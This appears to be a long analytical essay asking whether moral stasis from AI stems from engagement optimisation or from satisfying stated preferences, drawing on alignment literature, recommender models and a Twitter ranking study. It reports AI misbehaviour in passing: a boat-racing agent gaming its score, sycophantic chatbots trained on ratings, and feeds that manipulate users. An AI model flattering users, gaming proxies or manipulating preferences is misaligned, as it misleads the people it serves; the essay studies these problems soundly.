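# Moral stasis from AI: engagement optimisation or preference satisfaction as the cause

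## What are moral stasis, stated preference and engagement?

Moral stasis is a state in which moral attitudes have stopped responding to new reasons, experiences or objections, even if opinions still shift superficially. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that AI could cause it. They argue roughly that if nothing is objectively valuable, an AI system can only do good by serving the preferences people actually have, and that a powerful system that does this gives people little occasion to revise them. But "serving preferences" can mean giving people what they say they want, or it can mean maximising clicks, viewing time and return visits, on the theory that people click on what they want. These two aims often lead to different results, so a fear that is reasonable about one may be misplaced about the other.

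### Preferences without objective values

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral values exist objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three positions. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are not attempts to say something true. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that saying "stealing is wrong" did about as much as saying "stealing" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral judgements are attempts to say something true but always fail, much as an atheist thinks that people who talk about God are trying to describe something that does not exist. Non-objectivists think that there are moral facts but that they depend on us, as the price of a diamond does. A diamond is carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only as long as people treat it as worth $1,000.

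If no standard of value stands outside human attitudes, then it seems we must use those attitudes to judge what is "beneficial". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a design that fits this view. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell does not base this proposal on anti-realism, and a moral realist could accept it out of caution. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the wider family of views "preferentist". They reject preferentism but describe it as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values.

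Anti-realism leaves designers more than one option. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a designer might align a system with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel points out that even if values were real, designers would in practice have to work with people's beliefs about value, and he favours principles that people of different moral outlooks could endorse on reflection. An anti-realist can choose anything on his list, but she will choose it because she or someone else cares about it, so her choice still depends indirectly on human attitudes. That is enough to raise the fear of moral stasis, because a system built around present attitudes, however deep those attitudes are, aims at something that has always changed in the past.

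### Why an anti-realist can object to stasis

Anti-realists have at least three replies to the objection that, if there is no moral truth, people lose nothing when their attitudes stop changing, because there is no right answer to keep them from. None of these replies relies on moral facts.

People want to be able to correct themselves. Expressivists, the modern heirs of noncognitivism, hold that a moral judgement is closer to a desire than to a belief, and they have had to explain how anyone could doubt a desire. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, sets out the best-known explanation, which comes from Simon Blackburn. Blackburn says that we admire thinkers for being informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent. We can see that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and it would be smug to exempt ourselves. So a person who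 worries that her view of eating meat might be mistaken is worrying that she would not keep it if she became better informed or more imaginative. Bex-Priestley thinks this account has a limit, since an expressivist cannot coherently suppose that one of her own judgements would survive every improvement and still be wrong. That limit does not matter here, because the concern is with everyday doubts like the one about meat. Moral stasis removes the process by which a person would find out whether such a doubt was justified.

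People whom current attitudes ignore have preferences too. Suppose most people in a country are unconcerned about conditions in its prisons. The prisoners would like that attitude to change, so a system that helps each citizen keep his current views favours the majority's preferences over theirs. Even asking the prisoners may not help much. Gabriel draws on Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope tend to accept deprivation and ask for less than they would otherwise want. A system that takes their modest requests at face value can end up acting on the results of past discrimination. Some of those who might matter, such as people not yet born, cannot answer a survey at all.

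Anti-realists can also accept that some attitudes rest on factual errors. A man who wants harsh treatment for a minority because he thinks its members commit most of the local crime may soften when he sees the figures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, excludes cases where a user's values adjust naturally after a factual correction from its instructions for identifying conversations in which an AI has distorted someone's values. In moral stasis, the person's attitude stays the same even after the correction.

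A moral realist can also object that stasis might keep humanity from reaching the moral truth. The three replies above hold whether or not such a truth exists.

### What moral stasis is not

An attitude that never changes need not be in stasis. Bex-Priestley, following the philosopher Andy Egan, calls a judgement stable if it would survive every change that its holder sees as an improvement. Most people's condemnation of torture for fun is presumably stable in this sense. A good objection would change their minds, but there isn't one. This stability after reflection can look identical to stasis, because both produce the same answer on every survey. They differ in how the person would respond to a serious objection. But someone so stuck in his ways that he regards no change as an improvement also has stable judgements by this definition, so stability is only as good as the person's standards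 for improvement.

Lock-in occurs when a belief or value becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a case in which designers in 2026 build systems that take too little account of digital sentience or the far future. By 2050 humans see the omission, but the systems in control are too entrenched for anyone to modify. This is lock-in without moral stasis, because people's attitudes have responded to reasons even though their institutions have not. Moral stasis can also occur without lock-in, as in a society of forty moral camps, none of which listens to anyone, where no single value is dominant.

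Polarisation is a kind of movement in which groups move further apart. It can even result from people responding to reasons, if different groups hear different ones. The groups may later stop hearing objections altogether, but showing that they have requires evidence other than a widening gap in a poll.

Drift is harder to distinguish from stasis. In drift, people's attitudes change, but not in response to reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses one form, "value collapse", in which people who rely on AI assistants slide from a rich set of values towards thin objectives that are easy to optimise. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short, natural conversations with a persuasive chatbot produced a lasting shift in participants' moral values in a chosen direction. But it is unclear whether the participants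 were responding to good reasons or to a fluent and confident voice. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes the two by whether the user reflects on what the AI offered, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is really hers. People whom a chatbot can sway may be just as unresponsive to objections as people who never change their minds, so drift and stasis can occur together.

### Noise is not responsiveness

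It is tempting to look at how much people's answers change and conclude that their minds are open. Two bodies of evidence suggest caution.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, among them number of children, drinking habits, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which came back twice, with the order shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, the average participant answered the same case differently about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Participants switched most often in hard cases, with many considerations on each side. They had heard no new arguments between sessions,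 which were at most a few days apart. Some participants seem to have simplified their decision rule over time. Others just varied in their answers, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues stress that a record of choices does not by itself show why someone's choices changed.

Over longer periods, sociologists have asked whether changes of answer last. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of what goes on when an American adult answers the same survey question three times over four years. On the settled-dispositions account, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance:

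yₜ = αₜ + U + εₜ

Here yₜ is the person's answer in wave t, αₜ the average answer, U the baseline and εₜ the disturbance, which does not affect the next wave. The active-updating account adds a term ρyₜ₋₁, so whatever moved the person in one wave also affects their answer in the next. Vaisey and Kiley fitted both accounts to 536 sets of three-wave data covering 183 questions. The settled account fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the active-updating account in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. On civil liberties and gender, which are among the survey's closest topics to moral attitudes, the settled account fitted better in nearly nine cases in ten.

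So people's answers fluctuate but mostly return to where they started. This does not show that American adults live in moral stasis. Perhaps nothing happened in those four years that should have changed their minds, and Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes can still shift when circumstances do. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites longer-running panels in which attitudes change after major life transitions. The finding is more useful as a baseline, because it suggests that lasting change among adults was already rare between 2006 and 2014, before people discussed politics with AI chatbots. If much of a society's moral change comes from younger people forming different attitudes in the first place, an AI system could slow that change without affecting adults' attitudes.

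### Stated preference, revealed preference and engagement

Ruth, a hypothetical app user, has firm political views. When the app asks what she would like to see, she ticks the box for thoughtful posts from the other side because she sincerely wants to understand her opponents. But late in the evening, she taps on posts that insult them. When she discusses politics with a chatbot, she gives high ratings to the answers that agree with her.

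A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, whether in a survey, a rating or a choice of settings. Ruth's ticked box is a stated preference, and so are her ratings of the chatbot, which its maker asked her for. The box expresses a lasting wish about what sort of reader to be, and that wish conflicts with her ratings of individual answers even before anyone looks at her behaviour.

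Her taps are engagement, meaning measured use of a system: clicks, replies, viewing time, length of conversation. Whether she returns tomorrow or next week is retention. Neither is yet a preference of any kind. They become evidence of a revealed preference, what a person is taken to want on the evidence of their behaviour, only when someone adds a theory linking what people do to what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the theory that machine learning uses most often, called Boltzmann rationality:

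P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c grows with U, the utility she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. If Ruth is offered an insult and a thoughtful essay and taps the insult eight times in ten, then by the formula βU is higher for the insult by ln 4, or about 1.4, even if she regrets tapping it.

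Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects that possibility with the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do, and notes that circumstances can push people into acts that do not match their values. Gabriel adds that addiction and extreme short-sightedness can do the same. None of this proves that the box Ruth ticked shows what she really prefers. She may have ticked it because she likes to think of herself as fair-minded, in which case her taps show her preferences more accurately. The gap between the two is a fact about her, and we need a further argument to decide which one a machine ought to serve.

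A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing that matters. Gabriel's example is a boat-racing game in which an AI, rewarded for its score, circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Clicks and ratings can both be proxies for what Ruth wants. A proxy that tracks its target well enough under light use can fail badly once a powerful system optimises it.

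### Ranking a feed and training a chatbot

A feed is the stream of posts that an app shows when someone opens it. In a typical design, software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts Ruth follows and some from elsewhere. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely she is to tap each post, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The operator gives each of these actions a weight, and the software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals. Because Ruth taps on insults, they rank higher in her feed without anyone having to decide that she should see them. The operator could also add a term for how she answers surveys, which would change the ranking. Russell says that such algorithms typically optimise for clickthrough or something like it. He also claims that they learn to manipulate people into clicking more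 predictably, though the support he cites is a magazine article that he co-wrote. If he is right, optimising for engagement could lead fairly directly to moral stasis, because a person whose opinions have hardened is easier to predict.

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its makers then use preference learning, which means training a model on human judgements about which outputs are better. In the common version, people see two answers to the same question and pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a person picking answer A over answer B is

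1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same Boltzmann formula, applied to a stated comparison instead of a click. The makers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores. If the people comparing answers are like Ruth, agreement earns a high score, and the chatbot becomes more inclined to agree. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. A chatbot can become sycophantic in this way even if its makers use only people's stated preferences and no data on clicks or return visits.

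### Two suppositions

One way to find out whether preference satisfaction or engagement optimisation causes moral stasis is to imagine each operating alone. Suppose a system measures what people say they want without error and delivers it. Does moral revision still slow? Then suppose a system optimises only engagement and ignores what people say they want. Does moral revision slow, or do attitudes merely change?

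"Slow" here means that people exposed to the system respond less to a new reason, experience or objection than the same people would without it. Most adults revised their views little before the system, so the comparison has to be with that record. Any system would seem to cause stasis if the people exposed to it were compared with an ideally open mind. A change in opinion doesn't by itself show that people are responsive, since insults can shift opinions while people go on ignoring objections.

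| With error-free stated preferences | With engagement alone | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Revision slows | Revision slows | The cause is something the two share, such as aiming at people's present attitudes at all. Swapping clicks for surveys would not remove it. |
| Revision slows | Attitudes merely move | The fear properly concerns preference satisfaction. Engagement may still do harm, but the harm is drift or polarisation, and a switch to surveys could make stasis worse. |
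| Revision continues | Revision slows | The cause is a bad proxy. Asking people what they want, and acting on it, would be most of the cure. |
| Revision continues | Attitudes merely move | Neither aim produces moral stasis by itself. Any stasis comes from somewhere else, perhaps from people's own settled habits or from control over what the systems may say. |

Ruth's case complicates the first supposition. A system that perfectly measured her standing wish would show her the best arguments of her opponents, and she would probably revise her views more often than she does now, while a system that perfectly measured her verdicts on single answers would flatter her. Both would give her what she says she wants. Philosophers have proposed ways to choose between such wishes, such as asking what she would want if she were better informed, or what she wants to want. Without some such choice, "what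 people say they want" is not a single target, and the answer to the first question can depend on which of her statements the system counts.

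## Which of the two do people who fear moral stasis blame?

Most writers who fear moral stasis blame preference satisfaction or something similar, such as a machine that embodies the moral consensus of its day. Those who blame engagement mostly fear other harms, such as extremism and anger. The two groups use each other's examples, however, so they can seem to fear the same thing.

### Adaptive preferences

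The fear is older than AI. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe adaptive preferences, in which people's wants shrink, without anyone choosing it, to fit what they can get. He was arguing against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes out of the fox's reach does him no harm because he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

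The philosopher Martha Nussbaum illustrates Amartya Sen's observation about long misfortune in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently, and then they began to complain to local officials.

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all object to satisfying some of people's sincere wants. A perfect survey of the village would have found little demand for clean water, and a government that acted on it would have left both the village and the women's wants as they were. But these women were not in moral stasis, because they changed their minds once someone gave them a reason. Satisfying adaptive preferences leads to stasis only if it also keeps such reasons away. Nobody in the village was asking about water,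 so an AI assistant might keep those reasons away just by answering the questions people asked.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) suggests that a machine built to satisfy someone's preferences might gradually alter her surroundings so that she comes to want things that are easier to provide. He compares this with the way culture and propaganda shape people's wants to suit those in power. He raises it as an open problem for his own preference-satisfying machine, which does not optimise for clicks.

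### Consensus inside a machine

Kenward and Sinclair (2021) state the fear most fully, in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*. They call a machine moral if it works with some representation of values, as a self-driving car does if it has to choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children, but a fire alarm doesn't. Human rights are too general to settle such choices, so engineers have to build in something more specific, and Kenward and Sinclair expect that to be whatever most users already think. They cite a small group of studies in which people preferred machines whose moral judgements matched their own, and other research in which trust grew as a system kept doing what its users expected. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build machines that match their users' moral views.

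Kenward and Sinclair doubt that people would keep thinking for themselves if a machine agreed with everyone, though such a machine might be harmless if they did. For example, some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them, and people who rely on an autopilot can lose both the skill and the will to question it. Similarly, English employment law still contains rules written for masters and servants, partly because later rules relied on them and made them hard to remove. On their account, moral progress has come from minorities who won over majorities by argument, example and self-sacrifice. When people hand a decision to a machine, those minorities lose their chance to influence the decision.

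They argue that programming machines with more progressive values would not solve the problem either. An engineer who copies prevailing norms can claim some democratic legitimacy, but one who picks the values of the future has only his own judgement to rely on. People may also reject moral advice from a machine, which risks looking like both a do-gooder and an outsider. Psychologists have found that we tend to run down people who seem morally better than us, especially when we want to do what they advise against. This "do-gooder derogation" protects our self-image. We also discount the opinions of outsiders, and an argument from a group we distrust can even strengthen our opposing view.

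The evidence for this last step is indirect. Kenward and Sinclair knew of no study that had directly tested do-gooder derogation of machines. They also expected machines to be poor persuaders, because a machine can do little more than offer sensible reasons. Later experiments make that expectation doubtful. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That experiment concerned beliefs about facts, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reported lasting shifts in moral values too. The objection about legitimacy doesn't depend on any of this. Kenward and Sinclair declined to estimate the size of the risk, because few machines were making moral decisions in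 2021.

Training data can also preserve an old consensus without anyone choosing it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument without reference to users' preferences, stated or revealed. It uses the term "value-lock" for the risk that software built on a language model keeps repeating older, less inclusive ways of thinking. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they went back to write up earlier cases. A model trained before then would not reflect those edits. Bender and colleagues thought that retraining large models often enough to keep up was probably too expensive even for large corporations. That claim has dated, since AI companies now release new models several times a year. But the paper also says that news media tend to ignore peaceful protest,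 so even the newest training text may contain little about a movement.

The philosopher William MacAskill's argument doesn't need them either. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he uses "value lock-in" for an event after which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. He thinks advanced AI could cause this because software can copy itself exactly and need not die, so it might indefinitely pursue the goals someone gives it. A dictator could lock in values with an AI that ignored what the public wanted.

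### Human preferences as the target

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) blames preference learning. The people who judge a model's answers have the moral blind spots of their time. The model learns these blind spots from their judgements, and users then absorb them from the model. A chatbot trained this way in 1700 would presumably have learnt to accept slavery. On this account, the fault lies in stated preferences, although the people who judge the answers need not be the people who later use the model.

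Asking people again as their values change would not be enough, according to Qiu and colleagues, because a system that merely follows people's values still tends to reinforce the status quo. They built a set of tests around this idea. They trained language models on text from each of nine centuries, the thirteenth to the twenty-first, as stand-ins for the people of the time, and scored each one on 19 dimensions of morality, values and worldview. In the first test, an AI has to keep up with the stand-ins as the centuries pass. In the second it has to get ahead of them, and its total score is

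U = Σₙ Σₘ max(k ≥ m) sim(sₖ, aₙ)

Here aₙ is the AI's values at century n, sₖ is the values of the stand-in for century k, and sim measures how closely the two match. The inner sum can count a match with the ninth century nine times but a match with the first century only once, so the AI does best by resembling the latest stand-ins. In the third test, the researchers also train the stand-ins on the AI's answers, so the AI can speed up or hold back the history it learns from.

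These scores count later values as better. An anti-realist could accept that if she approves of how attitudes have changed since the thirteenth century. But the scores do not measure openness to reasons, so a system that used flattery to get people to adopt modern opinions would score as well as one that persuaded them with arguments.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, object to aligning AI with human preferences for a different reason. They note that some humans are sadists, and they think humanity's moral record suggests that such alignment could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that natural selection may have shaped our values without regard to whether they were right. Learning this would be like learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true,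 but you would have lost your reason for holding it. The worry remains even if there are no objective moral facts. If morality is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong may find out that people would give up that belief after such reflection.

Dale and Saad fear a powerful AI acting on bad values. It could do that on its first day, however quickly those values were changing. They allow that if our values are badly mistaken, an AI aligned with those values might cause a catastrophe no worse than the ones we cause by acting on them ourselves. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, raises the similar worry that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse.

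This kind of argument is about moral stasis only if it adds the premise that the AI also stops people from improving. Keswani and colleagues supply part of that premise. They point out that designers usually collect people's moral judgements once and then treat them as fixed, which leaves open which of a person's changing views an AI ought to follow. But an AI that follows people's old views doesn't necessarily stop them from improving.

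### Clicks

The best-known argument against engagement optimisation is Russell's in *Human Compatible*. Russell thinks an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing a user's preferences, so that her clicks become more predictable, than by learning what she already likes. People with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes.

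Suppose a moderate clicks on half the political posts she sees, whichever side they come from, while a partisan clicks on nine in ten from her own side. Turning the moderate into a partisan nearly doubles her clicks. Whether this applies to real algorithms depends on their incentives, but predictability alone can't be the goal, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing.

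The harms Russell lists are the resurgence of fascism, the collapse of the social contract behind democracy, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He thinks these happen when many people's attitudes move in a bad direction, which is different from moral stasis. A predictable person can also be open-minded. Someone who clicks on every serious criticism of her own side is easy to predict, but she may change her mind every month.

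Other criticisms of feeds have even less to do with stasis. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's recommendation algorithm treated outrage as a sign of interest and filled people's feeds accordingly. The complaint is that people get what they don't want. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that a Berkeley-led team that included Russell found that some recommender systems shape users' preferences, beliefs and moods. The team proposed that companies choose algorithms that stay closer to the way a user's preferences would naturally evolve. They assume that preferences will change, and object only to changes that the algorithm causes.

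### Borrowed examples

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn about assistants that hold users to their past values, and they explore this danger with a formal model. They cite research on recommender systems, echo chambers and filter bubbles in support, and liken a user's trust in a closely matched assistant to a filter bubble. But they also say personalised assistants pose a qualitatively different risk. Their assistant learns from whatever preferences users "state or reveal", so the warning doesn't distinguish between engagement optimisation and preference satisfaction.

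Qiu and colleagues have a similar problem. To show that chatbots could entrench values, they cite studies in which opinionated language models changed users' beliefs. These studies show that models can influence users, but a model that pushes its own opinion is a poor example of one that goes along with its users.

Kenward and Sinclair's main example, climate change, shifts the blame from what people say to what they do. They note that most Europeans claim to care about the environment at least as much as they care about other people, but behave far less well than this implies. The machine that Kenward and Sinclair worry about takes its standards from behaviour, or from laws that reflect it. Consulting it would then work like buying an "ethical" product, which can make people feel that they have done enough and are free to behave worse. This is an argument against revealed preference, since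 a machine that followed Europeans' stated values would press them to change. The objection about legitimacy would lose much of its force against such a machine, because the values would be the public's own, but the prediction that people would resent it would remain.

| Who | Cause they name | Harm they name | Is it moral stasis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster, Sen, Nussbaum | Satisfying wants that hardship has shaped | Continued deprivation | Only if new reasons stop reaching people |
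| Kenward and Sinclair | Consensus encoded in machines that people like | Norms that stop changing | Yes |
| Bender and colleagues | Old or unrepresentative training text | Software that repeats outdated views | In the software, and in people if they absorb it |
| MacAskill | Control over the goals of advanced AI | One set of values persisting for ages | Lock-in, with or without stasis |
| Qiu and colleagues | Blind spots in people's judgements of answers | Entrenched moral mistakes | Yes |
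| Dale and Saad | Human preferences as the target | Catastrophe | No |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Assistants aligned to users' past values | People and institutions slow to adapt | Yes |
| Russell, on feeds | Maximising clicks | Extremism and damage to democracy | Movement first, perhaps stasis later |
| Stanford HAI | Mistaking outrage for interest | Feeds full of unwanted anger | No |

### The best case for each reading

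The case against satisfying stated wants doesn't depend on companies being greedy or measuring those wants badly. Suppose Ruth, the app user who ticked the box for opposing views, asks an assistant for help with her taxes, her holiday and a letter to the council, and it helps her exactly as she wished. She never asks it about prisons, and she no longer needs the colleague who used to bring up prisoners while helping with her taxes, so she never hears what prisoners have to say. If everyone lives like this, moral revision may slow even though everyone gets what they ask for. The weakness in this argument is that people can also ask for correction, as Ruth did when she ticked the box. Dale and Saad make the related point that if people want their values to take account of the best available evidence, an AI aligned with their preferences has to take account of it too.

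Encoded consensus could explain how a whole society stops changing while individuals go on changing their minds. Suppose two people talk to a model that expresses the average view, and one softens her unusually harsh views while the other gives up his unusually far-sighted ones. Both have changed their minds, perhaps for reasons that seemed good to them, but the society has lost a dissenter who might have started its next change, and retraining the model on newer opinions doesn't bring that dissenter back. The argument is weaker if people use many models with different outlooks, or if they still argue mostly with each other.

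The best case against engagement optimisation is that it moves people's views, as Russell describes, and then leaves them stuck. Ruth's feed shows her opponents at their most insulting because those are the posts she taps. She drifts towards the extreme of her own side and comes to expect only insults from her opponents, so she ignores their good arguments too. This would explain why someone who asks for thoughtful opposition doesn't get it, which is hard to explain if the system is serving her stated wants. It would also mean that the two causes work against each other. Tomašev and colleagues concede that holding people to their earlier values might protect them from some harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights protections, so an assistant that kept to Ruth's older views might shield her from her feed's influence. To show that engagement optimisation causes stasis, though, critics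 would need evidence that such a feed makes people less responsive to good opposing arguments, not just more extreme.

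## How does a feed ranked by engagement differ from one ranked by stated preference?

A feed can change moral attitudes only through what it shows people. On politics, a feed ranked by engagement seems to show people more of their opponents than one ranked by what they say they want, but much of the extra material is hostile. The stated-preference feed is calmer, largely because it leaves out opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. On race and religion, the difference may be reversed.

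### Why people read more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party host to explain how a company with good intentions can serve people badly. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it because he thinks she loves chips, while she is hoping he will move the bowl out of reach. In the paper's model, the company that runs a feed wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay.

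The user reads posts one at a time, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control over when she stops. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without her reflective self being consulted. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether she continues. While she is still interested, each post is worth v to her on average, and after each post she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to her. The time she spends on each post would be worth W to her if she spent it on something else.

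Her session therefore has two parts. In the first, she reads posts she is glad to read. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each one leaves her better off by v − W. In the second, she would like to leave but keeps going for as long as the posts catch her impulsive self. This part lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two parts gives the value of the session to her, S, and its length, T:

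S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her reflective self can see this coming, so if S would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose a post is worth 2 to Ruth, the time it takes is worth 1, and she stays interested with probability 0.8. She gets five good posts on average, which leave her better off by 5 in total. Now suppose the company makes its posts harder to resist without making them better.

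| Chance that a post catches her impulsive self (p) | Posts she reads (T) | Value to her (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Any higher | 0 | 0 |

By the time Ruth is reading twice as much, the app is worth nothing to her, and if the company makes its posts any more tempting, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how tempting its posts are, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. The company would see its figures improve steadily until she suddenly went "cold turkey".

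The company can't avoid this by studying session lengths more closely, because sessions of the same length can differ in value to the user. Ruth reads eight posts when p is 0.75, and the session is worth 2 to her. If nothing tempted her and better posts kept her interested with probability 0.875, she would also read eight posts, but the session would be worth 8.

Some temptation makes Ruth better off if the posts that are harder to resist are also more enjoyable. For example, if v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, she is best off when p is about 0.55 and she reads about six posts. Her longest sessions run to more than fourteen posts and are again worth nothing to her. A company that maximises reading time therefore shows her posts that are more tempting than is best for her.

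Some experimental evidence suggests that what people engage with can differ from what they want on reflection. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations that matched their actual preferences than ones that matched their ideal preferences, and they enjoyed the former more. But they also felt that their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again, so a change that raises engagement can also lower retention.

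However, the model doesn't predict which political views a feed will show. Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to treat the reflective self's wants as the user's real ones, but nothing in the model makes the reflective self broad-minded. Ruth's impulsive self might tap on insults from the other side, while her reflective self would rather read clever people who agree with her. If a company served her reflective self perfectly, she might lose her only contact with her opponents. To find out whether people's considered choices are like hers, researchers have to ask them about actual posts.

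### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This second set is a useful comparison because it reflects whom participants chose to follow, without any prediction of what they would react to.

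Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They said whether each tweet was political, which way it leaned, how its author seemed to feel, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. They also answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some people took part more than once, which resulted in 1,730 pairs of timelines. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and most of their analysis in advance.

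The algorithm's tweets were more partisan than the newest-first tweets and more hostile to the author's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. (The standard deviation here measures how much participants' newest-first timelines differed from one another.) Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's tweets, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

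An earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives these effects as shares of political tweets. Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the tweeter's opponents, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the newest-first timeline. So the algorithm made the timeline somewhat more hostile, but much of the hostility was already there in tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

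When asked whether they wanted the tweets they were shown, people rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest-first ones, although they rated its tweets slightly higher overall. The algorithm therefore did worse on political tweets than sorting by time, which requires no knowledge of the reader. But the gap is small in absolute terms. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the algorithm's political tweets averaged 0.47 and the newest-first ones 0.52, so on balance people wanted both. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. It was therefore raising engagement while doing slightly worse at giving people the political tweets they said they wanted.

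The algorithm also showed people more tweets from their political opponents. Opponents' share of political tweets was 11 per cent in the newest-first timeline and 16 per cent with the algorithm, while the share from the reader's own side rose from 48 to 50 per cent. This is the reverse of the "filter bubble" that many people expect an engagement algorithm to create. Part of the reason is likely that Twitter could add tweets from accounts people didn't follow. Participants followed the accounts behind 69 per cent of the newest-first tweets but only 57 per cent of the algorithm's. The algorithm cut tweets from news outlets most, probably because outlets post so often that they crowd a feed sorted by time. Readers therefore lost some reporting, which, like opponents' tweets, can give people reasons to change their minds.

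Participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general, and the study compared the two timelines at a single moment. Over time, writers learn to produce what the algorithm promotes, and readers follow accounts it has shown them, so the newest-first timeline gradually comes to reflect some of the algorithm's effects. Milli and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how much engagement ranking changes what people see.

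### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. They put the tweets with a "yes" first, broke ties at random, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement timeline.

But the stated-preference timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. According to the supplement to the 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34 per cent of political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33 per cent in the stated-preference one. Readers apparently didn't mind hostility aimed at their opponents. The stated-preference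 timeline also had a smaller share of opponents' tweets than either the engagement timeline or the newest-first one.

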